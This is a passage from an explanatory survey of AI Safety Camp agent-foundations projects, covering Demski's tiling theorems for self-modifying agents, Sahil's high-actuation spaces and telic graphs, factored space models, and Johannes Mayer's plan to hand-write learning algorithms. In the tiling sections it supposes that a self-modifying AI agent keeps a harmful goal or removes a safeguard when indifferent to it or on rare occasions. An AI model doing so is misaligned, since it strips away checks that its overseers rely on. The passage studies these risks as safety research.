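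Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle, but Faith in Joint Argmax plays much the same role as the statement that T could not prove about itself, since it amounts to assuming that a choice the agent hasn't made yet will be good. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent must also have expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and others have shown how to do this without contradiction, but not in a form a computer could run.

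The theorem's protection is also limited. It holds for any utility function, so an agent with a harmful goal would keep that goal just as reliably. And since it rules out only a strict preference for modification, an agent that is indifferent to a safeguard might still remove it. The result helps AI trust AI far more than it helps humans trust AI. Demski had expected this, writing before the camp that researchers might solve this whole area, in which the AI's values are specified, without learning much about how people can trust AI. His plan went on to agents that serve people who are unsure of their own values, and then to agents that serve groups of people who disagree.

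### Agents that have not finished thinking

The theorems assume an agent that has already worked out every consequence of its beliefs. For more realistic agents, Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before there has been time to prove or disprove them. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, which is awkward for UDT, under which an agent defers to its early beliefs.

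Demski and colleagues use a biased coin to show what they want instead. Omega lets the agent watch some practice flips before the one that counts. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should learn from them and pay whenever the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. UDT gets both cases right when the uncertainty is about coins. They conjecture that extra conditions on logical induction would let UDT do the same when the uncertainty is about calculations, but they have not proved this.

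Demski also taught the subject to the team in weekly talks, which he recorded. When AI Safety Camp published the edition's results, a few of the recordings had been edited, and the rest were to go on YouTube eventually. These lectures may matter as much as the theorems, because the subject has many unpublished results and only one active researcher. According to *understanding trust overview presentations*, most of the team planned to keep meeting every Thursday after the camp.

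Later work has weakened the assumption that the paper's authors liked least. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which cites a Demski manuscript of September 2025, allows the agent to misjudge the value of its future choice by up to ε. Self-modification can then look at most ε better than the best ordinary action, because the error does not grow in the rest of the proof. For an agent that learns from experience, the average error falls to zero over time.

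An average can fall to zero even if the agent strictly prefers to modify itself on rare occasions, and one such occasion is enough to remove a safeguard permanently. The result also needs further conditions. One way to get it is to assume that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. Another way drops this assumption but requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, however rarely, and some of those may be harmful. Both still allow each modification to fix only one action. It is not yet known what happens when the successor has a separate set of beliefs.

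### Values in a mind that changes easily

Demski's theorems take the agent's utility function as given and address whether the agent will keep its way of pursuing it. Sahil's project for the ninth edition started from the earlier question of how values form, settle and get corrected. Sahil named conversations with Demski as a central source for the project, but he distrusts arguments from idealised agents, and Demski's theorems are arguments of this kind.

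To actuate something is to make it move or change. A high-actuation space is a setting in which changing things takes some time and effort, but very little. *High Actuation Spaces*, Sahil's proposal, gives imagination as an example. If someone asks you to picture a laptop with zebra stripes, you can do it almost at once and without noticeable effort, but part of your brain still has to physically rearrange itself.

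Hand gestures are another example. Hands can form countless poses, but people use only a small number of them, and anatomy explains little about which ones. Studying the middle finger wouldn't reveal that raising it is an insult. People copy gestures from one another and teach them to children as the correct ones, so new gestures seldom catch on, although the elbow bump did during the pandemic. Once a gesture is established, people can build on it, as friends do when they invent their own handshake.

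Currency works in a similar way. People accept banknotes because other people do. Anyone can create a new cryptocurrency in minutes, but a copy as good as an established one won't immediately have the same market value. In both examples, change is easy, yet some things persist because people keep reinforcing them.

Sahil's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Theories of superintelligence, including those built on optimisation, coherence and selection theorems, reason from idealised limits.
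2. Action can go on getting cheaper, but it never becomes free.
3. Systems near the limit may therefore behave differently from the limit itself, and need their own study.
4. Minds are such systems, and their values work like internal currencies. An idealised agent with fixed values is therefore a poor guide to how values form, settle and are corrected.

Sahil uses the history of money, from cows to coins to cards to cryptocurrency, to show how people come to treat very little as nothing. Suppose the amount of physical material per unit of money falls from 1 to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. On that scale it has almost reached zero. On the inverse scale, which measures thinness, the same steps run 1, 10, 100, 1,000, and infinity is as far away as ever. Both scales are correct. Sahil calls it a "chart slip" when someone switches between them but keeps the old sense of distance, and so mistakes "hardly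 any material" for "no material".

This doesn't refute any idealised theorem, since each still holds in the limit. Some results also cover agents short of the limit, and there an almost ideal agent behaves almost ideally. Richens and colleagues' bound on the error of an extracted world model holds for every depth above 1, and in Demski's proof, an error of ε causes a loss of at most ε.

Common knowledge, another of Sahil's examples of a limit, is different. Two generals who communicate by messengers, any of whom may be captured, can confirm a plan of attack as often as they like without reaching common knowledge of it. If each will attack only when certain that the other will, neither ever attacks. The objection therefore limits where idealised results apply, and researchers can often find where they stop applying by working out what happens when an assumption fails slightly.

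The objection is stronger against the assumption of a fixed utility function. If values keep one another stable, as conventions do, allowing for small errors won't repair a theorem that takes them as given. But Sahil offers only an analogy, and no evidence that an advanced AI's values would behave like a currency. They might be fixed, like the scoring rule in a chess program.

The central concept, actuation, is too imprecise to be wrong. Sahil gives no measure of it and says that the term depends heavily on context and on the agent. He would answer arguments from idealised agency with "you're not looking at the high-actuation space of this", but that reply could be given to any such argument.

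The more definite planned outputs included a formal trade-off between observing the world and controlling it, and a theorem that coordination, even with oneself, involves acquiring new terminal values (things valued for their own sake). Proving the theorem would matter for tiling, because it would mean that the agent with the red and green buttons could not solve its problem without changing its utility function. Sahil does not seem to have published either result.

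### From graphs of purposes to forecasts

The most concrete proposal to follow from the project was a funding application on Manifund by a member of Sahil's team. In an ordinary causal graph, an arrow from x to y means that x causes y. The applicant wanted to develop a "telic" graph, in which the arrow means that x is instrumental for y and the nodes are goals, values or commitments. In a company, for example, arrows might run from sales calls to revenue and from revenue to survival. If the sales department began to pursue its targets for their own sake, that part of the graph would disconnect from the rest. The applicant calls this telic decoupling and describes alignment as the task of preventing it.

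The plan was to spend four months, with help from the Topos Institute, trying to derive the new graphs by reversing an existing mathematical account of causal graphs. The applicant knew of no clear method for this and promised to publish a negative result if the attempt failed. The formalism does not seem to have appeared. The applicant justified telic graphs by expecting "extreme optimizers with coherent values" to have commitments more stable than their mechanisms, which fits poorly with Sahil's distrust of such idealised agents.

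At the tenth camp, Sahil led Autostructures with Murray Buchanan. The camp listed it outside agent foundations, and its team had 16 people, compared with five on Demski's. Autostructures explored having an AI system generate a formal model for each context from informal material such as a conversation, whereas researchers usually publish a fixed model for others to apply. The participants first designed interfaces on this principle and then applied it to causal loop diagrams, which show how quantities reinforce or dampen one another. They hoped it would help with risks such as deception, which they think no fixed definition captures. Tiling, by contrast, requires defining a property exactly before proving that it survives self-modification.

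Groundless, Sahil's group, offered three projects at the 2026 camp. Autostructures continued, now as a way to make use of the period when AI is cheap and fast but only moderately intelligent. MoSSAIC was to clarify where attempts to read the internal workings of AI systems may fail as the systems become more adaptive. Participants in *AI 2037*, the project on AI and integrity, were to make specific, conditional bets and collect evidence on both sides, so at least this part of the programme can be shown to be wrong.

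## World models whose structure people can read

Richens and colleagues proved that a world model can be recovered from an agent's choices, but their theorems don't show how the agent stores it. Developers could avoid that problem by designing the world model themselves from parts that people can inspect. Two leads at the camp's tenth edition worked towards this. Matthias G. Mayer studied a mathematical language for such models, and Johannes C. Mayer wanted to write the algorithms that build them.

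### Variables that fix one another

Researchers usually represent causes with a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In Judea Pearl's standard theory, data about which variables are statistically independent can reveal some of the arrows. A test called d-separation links the graph to the data. Suppose someone knows the values of a set of variables, Z. A walk from X to Y, along the arrows or against them, connects the two if every intermediate node where two arrowheads meet is in Z and every other intermediate node is not. If no walk connects X and Y, they are d-separated and therefore independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph.

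The method fails when some variables determine the values of others. In a gas, for example, the energies of the particles determine the temperature. Suppose a thermometer measures the temperature with a small random error. Once either the energies or the temperature is known, the other adds no information about the reading. Under the rules of d-separation, these two facts together would make the reading independent of both, but a working thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses an argument of this form to prove that no causal graph containing all three variables can have exactly the right independences.

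This matters for readable world models because people think in summaries. For example, the position of a cup in an image is a function of the pixels, and someone inspecting an AI system would want to find the cup. In episode 9 of the podcast AXRP (2021), Garrabrant's main complaint about causal graphs was "a failure to work well with abstraction". Recent methods still exclude variables that are functions of others. *Mask2Cause* (2026), which looks for causes in time series, assumes that no variable is an exact function of another. If Z only copies X a moment later, it is impossible to tell from the data which of them drives a third variable.

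### Histories instead of arrows

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) replaced the graph with a product of sets. The 2024 paper restates this framework as factored space models. Co-author Matthias Mayer reformulated the theory and found a more elegant proof of the main theorem, and Magdalena Wache wrote most of the text.

A factored space is a set of possible worlds, Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × ... × Ωₙ. Each Ωᵢ is a factor, and a world consists of one choice from every factor. Two coins and a die, for instance, give 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 worlds. The factors are statistically independent, and a variable is any function of the world. Three definitions do most of the work:

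- The history of X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X.
- X and Y are structurally independent if H(X) and H(Y) have no factor in common.
- X is before Y in structural time if H(Y) contains H(X), and strictly before it if H(Y) also contains something more.

New information can change a history. Once we learn that two coins match, the result of the first determines the result of the second, so the first coin's history now includes both coins. The history of X given an event C is the smallest set of factors that determines X within C and that C does not link to the remaining factors. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their histories share no factors given any value of Z.

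Garrabrant and colleagues prove that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when they are statistically independent given Z in every distribution where the factors are independent. The corresponding theorem for d-separation is a special case. Converting a causal graph means giving each node a separate factor for every combination of values its parents can take. If rain makes grass wet, the factors are whether it rains, whether the grass is wet if it rains, and whether it is wet if it doesn't. The history of rain contains only the first factor and the history of the grass contains all three, so rain comes first. For the nodes of the graph, structural independence agrees with d-separation, and structural time puts ancestors before descendants. The new definitions also apply to functions of the nodes, such as sums and averages, that are not themselves nodes in the graph.

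### Two bits and their XOR

Let A and B be independent bits, and let Y = A XOR B, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. With A and B as the factors, H(A) = {A}, H(B) = {B} and H(Y) = {A, B}. A and Y share a factor, so they are not structurally independent. Yet if B is a fair coin, Y is 1 half the time whatever A is, which makes A and Y statistically independent. Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B are 1. Then

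P(A = 1 and Y = 1) − P(A = 1) × P(Y = 1) = a(1 − a)(1 − 2b)

Unless A is certain, this is zero only if b is one half. If B equals 1 with probability 60 per cent, Y equals 1 with probability 60 per cent when A is 0 and 40 per cent when A is 1. The independence of A and Y therefore depended on the particular probabilities chosen. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this by biasing A, which is a slip, because a biased A makes B and Y dependent but leaves A and Y independent as long as B is fair. They also prove that an independence must be structural if it survives every sufficiently small change in the factors' probabilities.

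The same four worlds can have A and Y as their factors instead. B is then A XOR Y, so H(Y) = {Y} and H(B) = {A, Y}. Y now comes before B, the reverse of their order under the first choice of factors. The worlds are the same, so the causal claim depends entirely on the choice of factors.

Data can sometimes settle that choice. Suppose A and B both vary, and are independent for structural reasons, so H(A) and H(B) share no factors. Since B and Y together determine A, every factor in H(A) must be in H(B) or H(Y). None is in H(B), so all of them are in H(Y). The same argument works for B, so Y comes after both. Garrabrant proves this for every factored model of the data, including models with hidden factors.

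The argument requires someone to know that the independence is structural, and with two fair coins the data don't show this. All four worlds are equally likely, and each of the three pairs of variables is independent. A is independent of B and Y separately, but not of B and Y together. No assignment of histories can reproduce this pattern. Garrabrant had no reasonable way to treat this case and expected it to arise often when an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements.

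Structural time may also help explain why some concepts are easier to think with. Garrabrant adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. One could also describe the symbol by its number and by whether it is "bleen" (a blue 0 or a green 1) or "grue" (a green 0 or a blue 1). Both descriptions contain the same information, but whether the symbol is bleen or grue depends on two factors, while its colour depends on only one. People would presumably find an AI system's world model easier to read if it used the same factors they do.

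### Agents, interventions and efficient inference

These were the three applications in the title of Matthias Mayer's camp project, which drew partly on an earlier post by Garrabrant. The 2021 paper gives an idea of what each might involve, though Garrabrant warned that some of its suggestions would very likely be dead ends.

It defines what it means for an agent to observe an event. Let E be the event and W everything the agent cares about. The agent observes E if its choice is structurally independent of E, and also of W given that E did not happen. It can then safely act as if E were true, because if E is false, its choice does not affect W. In the coin game from Demski's paper, what the agent does after heads also determines whether Omega pays it after tails, so by this definition it has not observed heads. This fits with updateless decision theory, which advises the agent to pay after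 heads.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, and there can be more than one way to do this. Someone who wants to change Y in the XOR example could flip either A or B. Similarly, raising the temperature of a gas by one degree doesn't specify which particles should speed up. According to Garrabrant, this ambiguity can be ignored if the variable screens off its own history from whatever one cares about. Temperature meets this condition for someone who cares only about the thermometer reading, because the reading is the same whichever particles speed up.

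Efficient inference looks hardest. A set of four worlds can be split into two factors in only three ways, but a set of eight has 1,681 factorisations and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹. Hidden factors add more possibilities. Garrabrant did not know whether a program could always decide if a given time order follows from a list of independences, let alone quickly.

Matthias Mayer's team had two other members, and AI Safety Camp's one-line summary describes their work as theory to aid the design of interpretable AI systems. The team does not seem to have published a result on any of the three applications. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) extends the main theorem from finite sets of worlds to infinite ones, so it covers variables with continuous values, such as temperature. The camp deserves little credit for this, because the work grew out of a master's thesis at the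 University of Bonn, and the AI Alignment Forum's index of posts, *Finite Factored Sets*, lists several that Mayer wrote on the same extension before the camp. The paper's current version is dated 15 April 2025, so the project may have helped with revisions.

Mayer also shows, in a toy case, how the theory could be used to discover a cause that d-separation would miss. Suppose two variables each have some randomness of their own, and the first is independent of their sum for structural reasons. Then the first is a cause of the second. For example, if the total heat a house gets from the sun and the boiler doesn't depend on how much the sun provides, the boiler must be compensating for the sun. A standard test on the two variables alone would show only that they are related. Mayer hopes for more cases like this and eventually a general method, but lists causal discovery as future work.

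*Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) keeps the causal graph but explains d-separation in terms of the mechanisms that generate the data. Like the work on factored space models, it sets accidental independence apart. The main alternative to factored space models for relating levels of description is causal abstraction, which uses a separate causal model for each level and links them with maps. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), a high-level model counts as an abstraction of a detailed one if interventions have matching results in both. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that researchers need separate models only because a causal graph can't represent both levels at once. But researchers have already used causal abstraction to interpret neural networks, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues have only expressed interest in using factored space models for this.

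### Writing intelligence by hand

A language for world models doesn't supply a program that can learn one. Johannes Mayer wanted to write that program, first in The science algorithm at the ninth edition and then in Understand Intelligence at the tenth. The argument in the two proposals and in his post *Goal* runs roughly as follows:

1. Deep learning uses a simple program, stochastic gradient descent, to search for a neural network that performs well. The networks it finds are neither simple nor understandable.
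2. The key to intelligence is a set of algorithms that infer world models. These models must allow efficient prediction and planning, and let the system combine what it already knows in meaningful ways.
3. People can work out these algorithms and write them down, as they can write down quicksort.
4. If the algorithms stay constant and only the world model changes, people can reason about the system more easily.
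5. People could then aim the system at one narrow but decisive task, such as uploading a human mind to a computer.

Mayer considers this a very hard technical problem, but is "pretty sure" it is solvable and thinks a solution would probably save the world.

The success of learned systems counts against the third step. By late 2026, all the leading AI systems were trained neural networks, and no hand-written program came close to their range of abilities. Researchers once hand-designed the features that programs used to recognise objects, until networks learned better ones from data. Mayer can answer that he doesn't want to write the knowledge down by hand, since his system would learn its world model too. People have also built capable networks without understanding them, but that doesn't show that understanding is impossible. Still, the networks' success leaves little time for a slower method,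 and the tenth edition's team had three people.

The fourth step is less distinctive than it looks, because deep learning also has a short, constant, hand-written part (the training program) and a part that changes (the network's weights). People can read the program but not the weights, which hold the network's abilities. Mayer's system would be easier to reason about only if planning and the combining of knowledge stayed in the hand-written part. If its world model grew complex enough to do some planning, people would face the same problem as with deep learning.

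The discussion under *Goal* included a version of this doubt, that a learned world model might be unreadable even if the algorithm that builds it is clear. One person replied that this doesn't matter if people can change the algorithm so that the world model must have certain properties. For example, a program that draws maps could guarantee that every road leads somewhere, so nobody would need to check each map. The same person conceded that understanding intelligence would not by itself tell people which properties to require. Choosing those properties may be most of the problem in making an AI system safe.

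Another commenter there argued that networks are harder to understand than hand-written programs, citing a network that had learned modular arithmetic, the kind used for adding hours on a clock. A person would write a program that adds the numbers and subtracts 12 if the result is too large, but the network used Fourier transforms, which treat the numbers as waves. Even as tidy Python code, the network's method would be harder to follow. The example supports designing by hand where a simple method exists, though researchers did manage to work out what the network was doing. It is weaker evidence about recognising a tree, for which nobody has written a simple method.

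Another comment warned of "streetlighting", or looking only where it is easiest to look. For example, an explanation of how people move a sofa through a doorway might say that an object-recognition faculty passes the shapes of both to a mathematics faculty, which searches for a rotation that fits. This sounds like an algorithm, but it doesn't explain how the faculties do the difficult work.

The plan would also advance capabilities if it worked. Its main safeguard is that the algorithm would be given only a narrow task, working out how to upload a human. But such an algorithm would be useful for a great many other tasks, and anyone with a copy could change its aim, which readable code would make easier. One commenter argued that safety researchers could avoid this risk by starting from what they already know about brain-like AI, which learns a model of the world and uses it to choose actions.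 They could then improve existing plans for making it safe without doing new capabilities research.

### What Johannes Mayer's teams produced

The known output of the ninth edition's project is a ten-minute talk, *The Science Algorithm AISC 2024 Final Presentation*, and an accompanying post on "vector planning". Mayer said the talk covered a tiny part of three months' work.

For the tenth edition, he narrowed the question to how a system could find useful structure in a model of its world. Some of that structure is in the transitions between states, such as a long series of small movements that amounts to grabbing an object. Some is within a single state, such as the many details that together make up a tree. "Grabbing an object" and "a tree" each summarize details that completely determine them, so they are the kind of variable that factored space models can represent and causal graphs can't.

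The team studied this in toy worlds that a computer can simulate, which AI Safety Camp calls "simple but open ended computable environments". The team reported conceptual and theoretical progress on modelling these worlds efficiently and learning their patterns. It does not appear to have published a description of the worlds, or any algorithm, proof or experiment.
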